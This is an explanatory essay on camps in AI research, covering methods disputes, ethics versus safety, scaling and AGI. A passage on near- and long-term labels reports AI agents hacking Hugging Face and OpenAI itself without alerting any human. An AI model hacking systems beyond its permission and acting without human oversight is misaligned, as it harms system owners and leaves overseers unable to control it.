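# Rival camps in AI research and whether they disagree about the field's goals

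## What are the camps, and what would it mean for them to disagree about goals?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that can do what people need intelligence to do, such as proving a theorem or holding a conversation. Researchers have worked on it under that name since the 1950s, and for most of that time they have argued about how to build such machines. They have also argued about what the machines are for and which of their dangers matter most, and these arguments grew much louder after about 2010. People who follow the arguments often sort researchers into camps, meaning groups that share a view on methods or risks and that members or outsiders treat as a side.

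Camps in AI research can argue without having different goals, though the word "camps" suggests that their goals differ. Two doctors may argue over a treatment even though both want the patient to recover, or because one wants to prolong life and the other wants to relieve pain. The two arguments can sound alike to an outsider. To tell which kind AI researchers are having, one needs to know who the camps are and what evidence would distinguish a dispute about goals from other disputes.

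### Camps over methods

In symbolic AI, researchers build systems from explicit rules and representations that people can read. A symbolic program might contain the statement "all birds have wings" and a rule for drawing conclusions from it. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", spent much of his career on programs that reason in formal logic.

Connectionists build neural networks instead, which are webs of simple numerical units whose connections grow stronger or weaker as the network learns from data. Nobody writes the rules, and it is often hard to tell what the network has learned. The best-known connectionist is Geoffrey Hinton, who worked on neural networks for decades while they were out of fashion. Today's chatbots descend from this work. A hybrid camp wants to combine the two approaches, using networks to learn from data and symbols to reason about what the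 networks have learned. The psychologist Gary Marcus has long argued for this.

### Camps over aims and risks

The AI ethics camp works mainly on harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), the camp's central principles include fairness, transparency, privacy and accountability, and it gives special weight to the experience of the people AI systems affect. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, a representative figure, co-led Google's Ethical AI team until 2020, when she left in a dispute over a paper on the problems of large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

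The AI safety camp works mainly on preventing catastrophe from more capable AI, including the loss of human control. Its members speak of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Much of their technical work is on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what people intend or value, though people disagree about whose intentions and values those should be. Hinton also belongs to this camp. In recent years he has warned about AI that surpasses human intelligence and acts on its own.

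Accelerationists want AI developed as fast as possible with little regulation. Investors are at least as prominent among them as researchers. In 2022 several anonymous users of the social network X launched "effective accelerationism", and *Forbes* later identified one of them as the physicist Guillaume Verdon, formerly of Google. According to Xataka's *Racionalistas, altruistas eficaces y aceleracionistas*, their central claim is that any slowing of progress leads to the deaths of people whom technology would have saved. In a 2023 manifesto, the investor Marc Andreessen listed both "existential risk" and "tech ethics" as enemies, so accelerationists oppose both the safety camp and the ethics camp.

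A fourth group sees AI as a normal technology. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor named this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed nearly everything, but slowly and under human direction. They regard AI as a tool that people can and should keep control of, without drastic new policies. Narayanan said in a lecture, AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), that the framework holds unless a discontinuity arrives, such as AI that improves itself.

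Researchers who agree about methods can still disagree about risks. Yann LeCun, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are all connectionists, and they shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Yet LeCun has spent years calling the other two's warnings of existential danger overblown, as The Standard's *Doomers and boosters* (2026) notes.

Many researchers belong to no camp. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, describe people whose opinions fit neither the ethics stereotype nor the safety one, and groups that the usual two-sided picture omits, such as security professionals and open-source developers. Even within the ethics and safety fields, open conflict is rare. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 3,555 papers from the two fields and used a language model to classify them, checking part of its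 work by hand. They found that 95.4% of the papers neither discussed the other field's positions in any depth nor combined the two fields' concerns. A paper's silence is weak evidence of what its authors think, however, and the collection excludes the much larger body of research on making AI work better, whose authors may have no view on the dispute.

### Why "near-term" and "long-term" are poor labels

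Writers have often sorted the ethics and safety camps by time, with ethics researchers working on "near-term" problems and safety researchers on "long-term" ones. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) found that people used these terms for four different things: how advanced an AI system is, how far in the future its effects lie, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. One definition it examined, by the policy researcher Miles Brundage, took "near-term" issues to be those society is grappling with today and "long-term" issues to be those that arise mostly once AI is much more advanced. Because this defines one term by date and the other by capability, some important problems fit neither. For example, an algorithm already in use might entrench an inequality that lasts for generations. Prunkl and Whittlestone placed most of their own research roughly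 in this category of current systems with distant effects.

The labels "near-term" and "long-term" are also misleading about timing. Bristow and colleagues point out that bias and discrimination will be around for the foreseeable future, so they are not especially near-term problems. Calling them that can make the people who study them sound short-sighted, while "long-term" is a flattering label for people to apply to themselves.

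It has also become a strange word for loss of control. The mathematician Häggström, in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), proposed dropping it because forecasts had shortened so much. A careful estimate from 2020 put the median date for transformative AI three decades away, but by 2024 many forecasts were down to single-digit years. Häggström mostly sympathizes with the safety camp, and forecasts can be wrong, but events have since strengthened the point. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that swarms of its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) had hacked the software platform Hugging Face and OpenAI itself without alerting any human (Texas Public Radio, *The AI safety debate is confusing*, 2026). This was far from a catastrophe, but it was a failure of control. It is clearer to name the harm, whether discrimination or loss of control,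 and treat its date as a separate question.

### Six ways to disagree

Two groups of researchers can be at odds in at least six ways, and different evidence bears on each.

1. Ultimate goals. One person would be glad to see AI systems succeed humanity, while another wants people to stay in charge for good. Differences of this kind survive agreement on the facts. An interviewer can look for them by stipulating the facts ("suppose the system is certain to do as you ask") and then asking what people would want.

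2. Facts and forecasts. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #195* (November 2026), thought that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year, though they also might not. Narayanan expects AI's large effects on society to take decades, as he explained in Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026). Surveys can collect probabilities and dates, and events can check them. The questions need care, since Mowshowitz was dating a capability and Narayanan its consequences, and both could turn out to be right.

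3. Methods. One engineer would stop a chatbot from giving dangerous advice by writing explicit rules for it, and another by training it on examples. If both accept the same test of success and differ only over what will pass it, they disagree about methods.

4. Priorities under a limited budget. A foundation can pay for one project, and its advisers are split between auditing a hiring algorithm and studying whether AI models deceive their makers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe the whole divide between ethics and safety in much these terms, as a struggle over scarce attention and funding. One way to check is to ask people to divide a fixed budget and then a larger one. Someone who merely ranks the other project second will start to fund it as the money grows, while someone who thinks it worthless will not.

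5. Policy. Senator Bernie Sanders and the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon both called for significant restrictions on AI in September 2026, but Sanders wanted a treaty with China and Bannon wanted to cut China off from American AI technology. The evidence here is what people support when the measure is specific: signatures, votes, testimony, answers to a survey that describes an actual rule.

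6. Trust in each other's motives. Accelerationists accuse those who warn of catastrophe of fronting for companies that want regulation to crush their rivals. An experimenter could show people the same proposal under different names. If support moves with the name, distrust is doing some of the work.

Real disputes mix these kinds of disagreement, and the participants may misjudge which kind they are having. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI by citing a survey in which experts did not expect such AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on its arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone concluded that Etzioni and Bostrom differed more over how important and tractable it was to work on the problem now than over when such AI would arrive.

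Priorities can rest on facts or on values. The AI researcher Andrew Ng once compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He seemed to doubt that anyone could do useful work on the problem yet, and new evidence could remove that doubt. Someone who believes we should help the worst-off first may choose to work on AI and social justice whatever the forecasts are, and probably only a moral argument would change her mind. She and Ng might still give the same answer to a survey that asked only which topic deserves more money.

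It can also be hard to tell a difference in goals from a missing plan. In November 2026 critics accused Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, of "handoverism", meaning that it intended to hand power over to very capable AIs. Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, thought the company had no plan. The critics' charge implies that Anthropic wants a different future than they do, whereas a company without a plan may want the same future and not know how to reach it. Anthropic's conduct might look much the same in either case, so it is worth asking people what they want, under stated assumptions, as well as watching what they do.

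### One concept, rival conceptions

Almost anyone in these debates would agree that AI should be safe and benefit people. Häggström thinks the ethics and safety camps share a goal of this kind, and so finds their hostility to each other strange at first glance. How much such agreement matters depends on the distinction Rawls (1971) drew in *A Theory of Justice* between a concept and the various conceptions of it.

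The political philosopher Rawls observed that people with very different ideas of justice can still agree that institutions are just when they make no arbitrary distinctions between persons and strike a proper balance between competing claims. They can agree because this description leaves open which distinctions are arbitrary and which balance is proper. The shared description is the concept of justice, and each person's way of filling in "arbitrary" and "proper" is a conception of it. A socialist and a libertarian can share the concept while holding different conceptions. Rawls took this distinction from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart and wrote that it "settles no important questions".

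The term "safe AI" is similarly open, since it doesn't specify who should be safe or from what. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) found three conceptions of the field among people who describe their work as AI safety. The broadest, the Safety Conception, includes any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. The Catastrophic Conception restricts the field, wholly or mainly, to catastrophic risks from future systems. The Engineering Conception restricts it to work that uses the methods of safety engineering, such as identifying hazards and estimating how likely they are.

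The choice of conception affects what counts as safety research. A study of racial bias in face recognition counts under the Safety Conception but hardly counts under the Catastrophic Conception. A philosophical argument that a superintelligent machine might pursue alien goals counts under both, but not under the Engineering Conception.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini also suspect that many safety researchers would endorse the broad definition if asked, but in practice treat work on bias or privacy as marginal. If so, asking researchers whether AI safety means preventing harm from AI will overstate how much they agree. It would be better to describe an outcome and ask whether it would count as success. Suppose that no AI system ever escapes human control, but employers and police forces use obedient systems to discriminate on a large scale. People who disagree about whether that world is safe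 have different conceptions of safety.

Even then, the two may want the same things, since the first may use "safe" more narrowly and object to the discrimination in other terms. Some critics reject the safety camp's aims because of the ideas about humanity's future associated with them. Bristow and colleagues use Rawls's distinction to suggest that one can reject that conception of AI safety and still keep the concept.

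The word "safety" does not cover every goal, however. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue for the Safety Conception partly to bring research on social harms into the same field as research on catastrophe. But they accept that questions about power and legitimacy do not fit naturally into the language of reducing harm, and that justice for people whom AI has already harmed is a separate aim. A researcher may object to a few companies deciding how AI develops even if those companies' systems never hurt anyone.

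## Did researchers who fought over methods want different things?

AI researchers fought over methods decades before the ethics and safety camps existed. Enough time has passed to see which of those methods worked, and historians have asked many of the participants what they were trying to do.

### The perceptron controversy

In 1957 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt proposed the perceptron, an early neural network. Its input units formed a grid called the "retina". Association units, each connected to a small share of the grid, sent signals to output units, which added up the signals they received and fired if the total passed a threshold. After a wrong answer, a rule adjusted the weights on the connections into the output units. Rosenblatt claimed that this rule would find weights that gave the right answers if any existed, and this was later proved.

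The US Office of Naval Research paid for the work and announced it at a press conference in July 1958. A simulated perceptron correctly judged whether a square was on the left or right of its field of view in 97 out of 100 cases. Olazaran (1991) points out in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* that it could not have told squares from triangles, because it compared shapes only by how much they overlapped on the retina. *The New York Times* nonetheless reported that the Navy expected the machine to walk, talk and be conscious of its existence.

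Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, had been at school with Rosenblatt and had tried neural networks before giving them up. At MIT, he and the mathematician Seymour Papert set out to prove what perceptrons could not do. They published the results in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*.

The simplest case is an output unit that should fire when exactly one of its two inputs is on. The inputs have weights w₁ and w₂, and the unit has threshold θ. To fire for either input alone, the unit needs w₁ > θ and w₂ > θ. To stay off when both inputs are off, it needs θ ≥ 0. But then w₁ + w₂ > 2θ ≥ θ, so the unit also fires when both inputs are on. An intermediate unit that receives both inputs solves the problem, since it can fire only when both are on and send the output unit a strong negative signal.

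On a larger retina, the corresponding task is to tell whether the number of active points is odd or even. Minsky and Papert proved that at least one association unit must take input from the entire retina. This defeats the purpose of the design, which was to reach a judgment by combining many small, local observations.

They proved something similar about deciding whether a figure is all in one piece. A long figure in two pieces can be drawn so that a change at either end joins the pieces, but making both changes leaves two pieces again. To classify these figures correctly, the perceptron needs each change on its own to push the output unit's total over the threshold. If every association unit takes input from only a small patch, no unit is affected by both changes, so the two increases add up and the total stays over the threshold. The perceptron then wrongly classifies the figure with both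 changes as being in one piece. An ordinary computer program can do both tasks easily.

These theorems were correct, but they were about networks with a single layer of adjustable weights, and many readers took them to show that neural networks in general were a dead end. Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgement" that extending the work to more layers would be sterile, and they called testing that judgement an important research problem. Neural network researchers already knew that extra layers could compute functions that a single layer could not, but they lacked a good way to train them. Rosenblatt's 1962 book has a section on "back-propagating" error correction, but the effective procedure of that name that trains today's networks became widely known only in 1986.

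The book was not the only cause of the field's decline, either. By the time it appeared, Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had moved on to signal processing, and the group at the Stanford Research Institute had lost its neural network funding in 1966 and turned to robots. Rosenblatt was short of money too, and ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, had chosen to back symbolic AI. Marvin Denicoff, who managed grants at the Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran that his office could offer $40,000 or $50,000 at a time, while ARPA could offer hundreds of thousands or even millions.

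Money was also part of the motive for writing *Perceptrons*. Minsky told Olazaran that neural network researchers "were trying to get money to build bigger machines" and did not seem to be getting anywhere. Papert later told the story as a fairy tale in *One AI or Many?*, an essay available on Daily Papert. In it, two sister sciences, one natural and one artificial, got on well until Lord DARPA arrived with the largest coffers in the kingdom. The artificial sister then sent two huntsmen, Minsky and Papert, to kill the other. The tale simplifies where the money came from. Minsky's early work drew on funding from the Office of Naval Research as well as the Air Force, according to Communications of the ACM.

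Status also mattered. One computer pioneer was still furious years later that the Smithsonian had displayed a perceptron beside John von Neumann's computer, as if the two were equally important. Charles Rosen, who led the neural network work at the Stanford Research Institute, suspected that Minsky resented an upstart winning fame in a field Minsky had abandoned. Rosen was on the losing side, so his suspicion is weak evidence about Minsky, but it shows how personal the dispute had become.

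Rosenblatt believed the two sides also had different aims. In the preface to *Principles of Neurodynamics* (Rosenblatt, 1962), he listed three reasons for the hostility to his work: the lack of rigor in his early reports, the excited newspaper coverage and, perhaps most important, a failure to see that his motives differed from those of engineers. "A perceptron is first and foremost a brain model," he wrote. He wanted to understand natural intelligence, and inventors were welcome to use whatever he found. In a later report, his Cognitive Systems Research Program at Cornell likewise described its main concern as the study of the central nervous system, though the report also included a trial of perceptrons for classifying particle physics images.

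If the aim is to model a brain, Minsky and Papert's theorems look less damaging. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied to them in 1970 that people cannot see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots. A machine that could would be a worse model of human perception. Olazaran regards this as a debating tactic, in which builders praised their machines as machines when they worked and as likenesses of fallible humans when they failed. That is partly true, because Rosenblatt had also promised reporters that perceptrons would recognize faces and translate speech. But he had set out the difference in aims years before *Perceptrons* appeared, so he did not invent it to escape the theorems.

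Both camps also included researchers who wanted to model the mind. According to Dreyfus (1991), Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, leading symbolic researchers, held that the brain and a suitably programmed computer shared a functional description at some level of abstraction. Like neural network researchers, they wanted to explain thought, but they disagreed about method because they thought the brain's wiring was the wrong level at which to explain it. If someone had shown in 1965 how to train a large network with many layers, Minsky would have lost his main technical objection without having to change his goals.

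Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, attributes the harsh reading of the theorems to symbolic AI's growing institutional power. He argues persuasively that the theorems alone did not settle the matter. In his earlier thesis, he goes further, arguing that technical superiority can never explain how a scientific controversy ends, because the controversy itself decides which side is superior. This seems too strong, since nobody in 1969 could train deep networks well and computers had very little power. Even Marshall Yovits, who had backed Rosenblatt at the Navy, thought a larger machine would have been pointless at the time.

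Citation records show how long the division lasted. In *Neurons Spike Back*, Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018) mapped the 100 most cited authors in 27,656 publications that mentioned artificial intelligence, linking authors who were cited together. The map split into a symbolic community and a connectionist one. Symbolic work led from the early 1960s, and connectionist work clearly regained the lead only in the mid-1990s. Being cited together is a poor guide to agreement, though, since the symbolic community includes Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle, two of symbolic AI's best-known critics.

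Researchers in the same history differed more clearly over what counts as success. In 2012 a neural network from Geoffrey Hinton's group won an image-recognition contest by about ten percentage points. A computer vision researcher told Cardon and colleagues that the defeated experts had believed they should understand why a program works and be able to justify each step. The winning network had tens of millions of adjustable numbers that nobody could interpret. Such a result should delight researchers who want accurate labels, but those who want a theory of vision learn little from it.

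### Neats and scruffies

Symbolic researchers also argued among themselves. In the 1970s Roger Schank, who built programs meant to understand stories, divided them into "neats" and "scruffies". Neats such as John McCarthy looked for a few general principles they could state in formal logic, so that they could prove what a program would conclude. Scruffies such as Schank and Minsky suspected that the mind was a large collection of special-purpose tricks, and preferred to build programs and see what happened.

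A person who reads that a man ordered lobster in a restaurant, paid and left will assume that he ate the lobster. Schank's programs made the same assumption using a "script", a stored outline of what usually happens in restaurants. Neats saw a script as a patch that worked for restaurants but explained nothing about reasoning in general. McCarthy wanted axioms about actions and their effects that would apply anywhere. The scruffies could answer that the list of axioms seemed endless. Logicians even needed a way to state that ordering lobster does not change the color of the walls, a difficulty that McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named the frame problem in 1969.

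McCarthy and Minsky had begun as allies, and with two colleagues they wrote the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field its name. Both wanted machines with common sense. McCarthy did not require them to reason as people do, whereas Schank was trying to explain human understanding, so their aims differed somewhat. But a program that could follow any simple story would have impressed all three, and they disagreed mainly about how to build one. In a 1991 essay, Minsky argued that neat and scruffy methods each had characteristic weaknesses and that researchers should combine the two.

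Neither the neats nor the scruffies won for good. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig once wrote in their standard textbook that some people saw the field's turn to probability theory and rigorous experiments as a victory for the neats. In a later edition, they suggested that deep learning, which often works for reasons nobody can prove, might be a comeback for the scruffies. Researchers could switch sides without giving up their ambitions.

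### Machines that think and machines that help people think

Some computer scientists wanted machines mainly to make people more capable. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed a "man-computer symbiosis", in which people would set the goals and judge the results while computers did the routine work. He expected machines to outthink people eventually, and wrote that the partnership might last 10 years or 500. Douglas Engelbart's 1962 report *Augmenting Human Intellect* treated the partnership as the goal. His group at the Stanford Research Institute later built the first computer mouse and an early system for editing linked documents on a screen.

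Licklider and Engelbart could work together without conflict while computers were weak, but their views would diverge if a computer could do some intellectual job just as well without a person. Licklider's argument would then give no reason to keep the person involved. Engelbart wanted people to get better at solving hard problems, and a machine that solved the problems for them would not achieve that. Because they had different aims, better evidence about what computers can do would not remove the disagreement.

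Jonathan Grudin, a researcher in human-computer interaction (HCI), examined his field's relations with AI in a 2009 article, "AI and HCI: Two Fields Divided by a Common Focus". AI researchers tended to pursue ambitious, distant goals on expensive machines. HCI researchers tried to improve equipment that many people would soon be using, and judged their work by whether it helped those people. The two fields competed for money and talent. In Grudin's account, HCI flourished during the "AI winters", when funding for AI collapsed, and grew more slowly when AI was in favor. The timing does not prove that either field took the other's money, since the spread of personal computers would have drawn people into HCI anyway.

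As with the perceptron, competition for funds made the two sides look more opposed than they had to be. Licklider ran ARPA's computing office from 1962 and paid for both kinds of work. Some disputes were about methods, even though they looked like disputes over whether computers should replace people or assist them. In 1997 Ben Shneiderman, who wanted people to control software directly, debated Pattie Maes, who wanted software agents to act on people's behalf. Both wanted to help the user, and by the end they largely agreed that agents could work in the background while people kept a clear, predictable interface.

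### The dispute over scaling

The main dispute over methods today is about scaling, which means improving models by using more computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Its best-known text is "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and reward. Sutton argued that researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge of a subject into their programs, which helps for a while, but progress then stalls and a general method that uses far more computation eventually outperforms them. He argued that this happens because computation keeps getting cheaper. In chess, for example, the program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search, which disappointed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Speech recognition and computer vision followed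 a similar course.

Measurements of language models strengthened the argument. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text, fell smoothly as the model grew. Doubling the number of parameters cut the loss by about 5%, as long as data and computing power did not run short. Companies could use this law to plan ahead, but not to predict which abilities a lower loss would bring.

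Sutton wrote the scaling camp's favorite essay, but he rejects language models, the method the camp prefers. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called them a dead end because they imitate what people have written and do not learn from the consequences of their own actions. He expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them.

Yann LeCun has different reasons for arguing against relying on language models. He holds that text carries too little information about the physical world, and that an intelligent system needs a "world model" to predict the results of possible actions and choose among them. In a 2022 paper he proposed networks that learn from video by predicting an abstract summary of what comes next, ignoring details such as the movement of every leaf. He also argued that longer answers are more likely to contain errors. If a model has a chance e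 of going wrong with each word, an answer of n words is entirely right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks rapidly as n grows. With e at 1%, an answer of 1,000 words would almost never be entirely right.

Gary Marcus and other advocates of neuro-symbolic AI, the hybrid approach, argue that neural networks are good at recognizing patterns but unreliable at following rules in unfamiliar situations. A calculator multiplies long numbers reliably because it manipulates symbols according to fixed rules. These researchers want to build that reliability into the AI system itself.

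By late 2026 several of the critics' specific predictions had failed. LeCun said in January 2022 that no text-trained model, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn that an object resting on a table moves when someone pushes the table. ChatGPT could answer such questions within about a year. The argument from compounding errors assumes that mistakes are independent and that a model cannot fix them, but models now check and correct their work, and they often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Marcus published an article titled "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in March 2022, and AI has made extraordinary progress since.

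The critics' broader claims are harder to judge. Today's leading systems differ from the text predictors of 2022 in more than size. Their developers also train them on images and use reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning, which is closer to what Sutton wanted. LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to found a company devoted to world models, but it is not yet clear whether they will do better in the physical world, as he claims.

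The neuro-symbolic camp's best examples come from mathematics. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry solved olympiad geometry problems by combining a language model, which suggested extra lines and points to draw, with a symbolic program that worked out what followed from them. Its companion AlphaProof wrote proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step, and learned from the attempts that passed. Together, AlphaProof and a later version of AlphaGeometry scored at silver-medal level at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. A year later, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal level while writing their proofs in ordinary language, without a proof checker. By late 2026 AI systems had settled major open problems, and mathematicians often used proof checkers to confirm the results.

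Both sides can cite this record as support. A proof checker is symbolic AI in a pure form, and it can guarantee that a proof is correct, which no neural network can do on its own. But it contains no expert knowledge of how to find a proof. The network learns that, much as Sutton would have predicted. The two sides still disagree about whether symbols belong inside the system's reasoning, as Marcus proposed, or outside it, as tools that the network uses. Experiments can settle this, and a person on either side could be wrong about the method and still get what they wanted.

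### How well did researchers know their colleagues' views?

Disputes over methods can also look larger than they are. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) tested this in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers can handle human language. They ran the survey from May to June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, and asked respondents whether they agreed with a series of controversial statements. Respondents also estimated what share of the field would agree, choosing one of five ranges from 0–20% to 80–100%. The results cover 327 people who had each written at least two recent papers for the field's main conferences and journals, about 5% of the 6,323 who qualified.

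Respondents misjudged each other's views most on scaling. The statement was that existing techniques, with all the computing power and data that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP. On average, respondents predicted that 47% would agree, but only 17% did.

| Statement | Average prediction | Actually agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques could solve practically any important problem | 47% | 17% |
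| The main ethical problems come down to data quality and accuracy | 47% | 25% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 58% | 72% |
| Ethics can sometimes conflict with scientific progress | 59% | 74% |
| Researchers should draw more on other disciplines | 53% | 82% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks (standard tests) | 65% | 88% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language | 49% | 51% |
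| It is unethical to release a system that is easy to misuse | 57% | 59% |

Respondents accurately predicted that the field would be divided over artificial general intelligence (AGI). In the survey, 58% agreed that understanding AGI's potential development, benefits and risks should be a significant priority, and 57% agreed that recent large models were significant steps toward AGI. Respondents used their own definitions of AGI.

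These results are similar to false polarization, the belief that two groups are further apart than they are, but not identical. Respondents thought the field was evenly split over scaling, when a large majority was on one side. They misjudged the size of a camp, and the survey did not ask how extreme they thought its members were. Still, someone who thinks half of her colleagues hold a view that only a sixth of them hold will greatly overestimate the conflict.

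Michael and colleagues suggest that part of the pattern could simply reflect people's tendency to guess near 50% when they have no idea what others think. This fits most of the table's large errors, where the prediction is closer to 50% than the true figure is. The accurate prediction on AGI is also less impressive if people were guessing this way, because the true figure was near 50%.

Such guesswork cannot explain everything, however. About half of respondents thought that some important problems would require explicit representations of linguistic structure, and about half thought that some would require assumptions designed by experts. A guess of 50% would have been about right in both cases, but the average predictions were 12 to 19 points too low. Overall, people overestimated support for scaling and underestimated support for its rivals, perhaps because the most vocal researchers gave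 them a false picture of their field.

The sample had its own biases. Of the respondents, 58% were from the United States, compared with 35% of the membership of the field's professional association, and only 3% were from China, compared with 9%. Twitter was where 37% had heard about the survey, and 73% worked in academia. If scaling enthusiasts were busy in industry and did not reply, the 17% is too low. Some answers also varied by location. In the United States, 61% of respondents thought that a text-only model could understand language, compared with 31% in Europe. But the academic tilt did not explain the gap on the question about other disciplines. Among industry respondents alone, 68% agreed, still well above the 53% that people had predicted.

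The wording may also matter. "Practically any important problem" is a very strong claim, and some people may have predicted support for a more general enthusiasm about large models. The survey also shows what researchers believed in 2022, and some of those beliefs were wrong. Today it would be hard to find a major language problem whose solution required hand-built linguistic structure.

Opinions did not sort neatly into two camps either. The strongest statistical pattern in the answers, a split for and against scaling, accounted for only 11.7% of the variation. The strongest correlation between different parts of the survey, a moderate 0.43, was between thinking that the field focused too much on scale and thinking that private companies had too much influence over it. This link recalls the perceptron controversy. Few universities can afford to train the largest models, so an argument about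 whether scaling works is also about who gets to do important research. Among academics, 82% thought that companies had too much influence, compared with 58% of people in industry.

### What researchers say they are trying to do

A later survey, *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025), asked researchers directly about their goals. It collected complete answers from 303 researchers in fields including NLP, machine learning and neuroscience between November 2024 and January 2025. Asked to choose all of their research goals from a list, 72.5% chose adding to scientific knowledge, 58.1% creating practically useful technology, 21.8% discussing how technology and society interact, and only 16.2% creating intelligent technology. The last figure may be too high, since people interested in intelligence were probably more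 likely to take part.

Researchers can use the same models for different purposes without being in conflict, since people can choose several goals. A linguist who studies a language model to learn about grammar does not have to oppose an engineer who wants it to answer customers' questions, though they have reason to compete if one grant has to cover both.

Researchers' goals were somewhat related to their views on whether AI systems are intelligent. About 71% of respondents denied that current systems based on language models were intelligent, and 60% doubted that future systems built on similar technology would be. A 2025 panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence found similar doubts about whether neural methods alone would reach human-level intelligence. In the survey by Højer and colleagues, people who wanted to create intelligent technology were more likely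 to call current systems intelligent, though the association was weak. Having that goal may have led them to judge the systems more generously, or they may have chosen the goal because they were already optimistic about the technology.

Respondents' criteria for intelligence, however, did not vary significantly with their research goals. More than 80% chose generalization, adaptability and reasoning. The survey also asked how widely they thought other researchers in their field shared their notion of intelligence. About 45% thought that more of their colleagues would agree with them than disagree, 35% were unsure, and 20% believed that they were in the minority. Respondents did not have to predict a percentage, so their answers do not show how far they misjudged their colleagues' views. The answers do suggest that many researchers were unaware of how much they agreed, at least about which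 abilities matter. Researchers who chose "reasoning" may still have different ideas of what it is.

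## Do AI researchers agree that human-level AI should be the aim?

Few researchers in the survey by Højer and colleagues said they were trying to create intelligent technology, but the leading AI companies are spending vast sums on creating it. The companies usually call their goal artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that matches people across the full range of intellectual tasks. Some researchers think AGI should be the field's aim. Others think it is too vague to be an aim, object to the ideas that inspire it, or would rather build very capable AI that is narrower or less independent.

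### The case for AGI

People who want AGI can point out that the field began with a similar goal. In their 1955 *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues started from the conjecture that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence, once it was described precisely enough. They wanted machines to use language, form concepts, solve kinds of problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. Half a century later, McCarthy and Minsky both complained that the field had moved away from this goal toward narrow applications.

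Their actual proposal was more modest. Ten men would work for two months, hoping for a significant advance on "one or more" of the problems. The proposal does not mention human-level intelligence or a single machine that could do everything. It lists seven topics, including networks of artificial neurons and the role of randomness in creative thinking, which separate groups could have studied without combining their results. Even if the founders did want AGI, their successors are free to want something else.

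A better argument is that AGI would be very useful. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, used to describe its plan as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. People use intelligence to cure diseases and design power stations, so a machine with general intelligence could help with all such work at once. A general model can also overtake a specialized one at the task the specialized one was built for, as happened in the mathematics olympiads.

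The usual reply is that many of the promised benefits do not require AGI. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, for example, is very useful to biologists even though it can only predict the shapes of proteins. How many of the benefits such systems could deliver is partly a question of fact, and two people who both want cures for diseases could disagree about it.

Disputes about when AGI will arrive can also be mistaken for disputes about whether to want it. Fortune (2025) contrasted Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who thought AGI could come as early as 2026, with Yann LeCun, who had doubts about scaling up language models. LeCun also wants human-level AI, and his disagreement with them here is about methods and forecasts.

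### Is AGI too vague to be a goal?

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues that the field should not use AGI as a guiding goal at all. The 16 co-authors include Margaret Mitchell, who used to co-lead a team at Google with Timnit Gebru, and two researchers who still work at Google, which is trying to build AGI.

Their most basic complaint is that people use the term to mean different things. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by the ability to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. According to press reports from December 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a different test, under which OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. The AI researcher François Chollet has proposed that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tests that are easy for people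 but impossible for AI.

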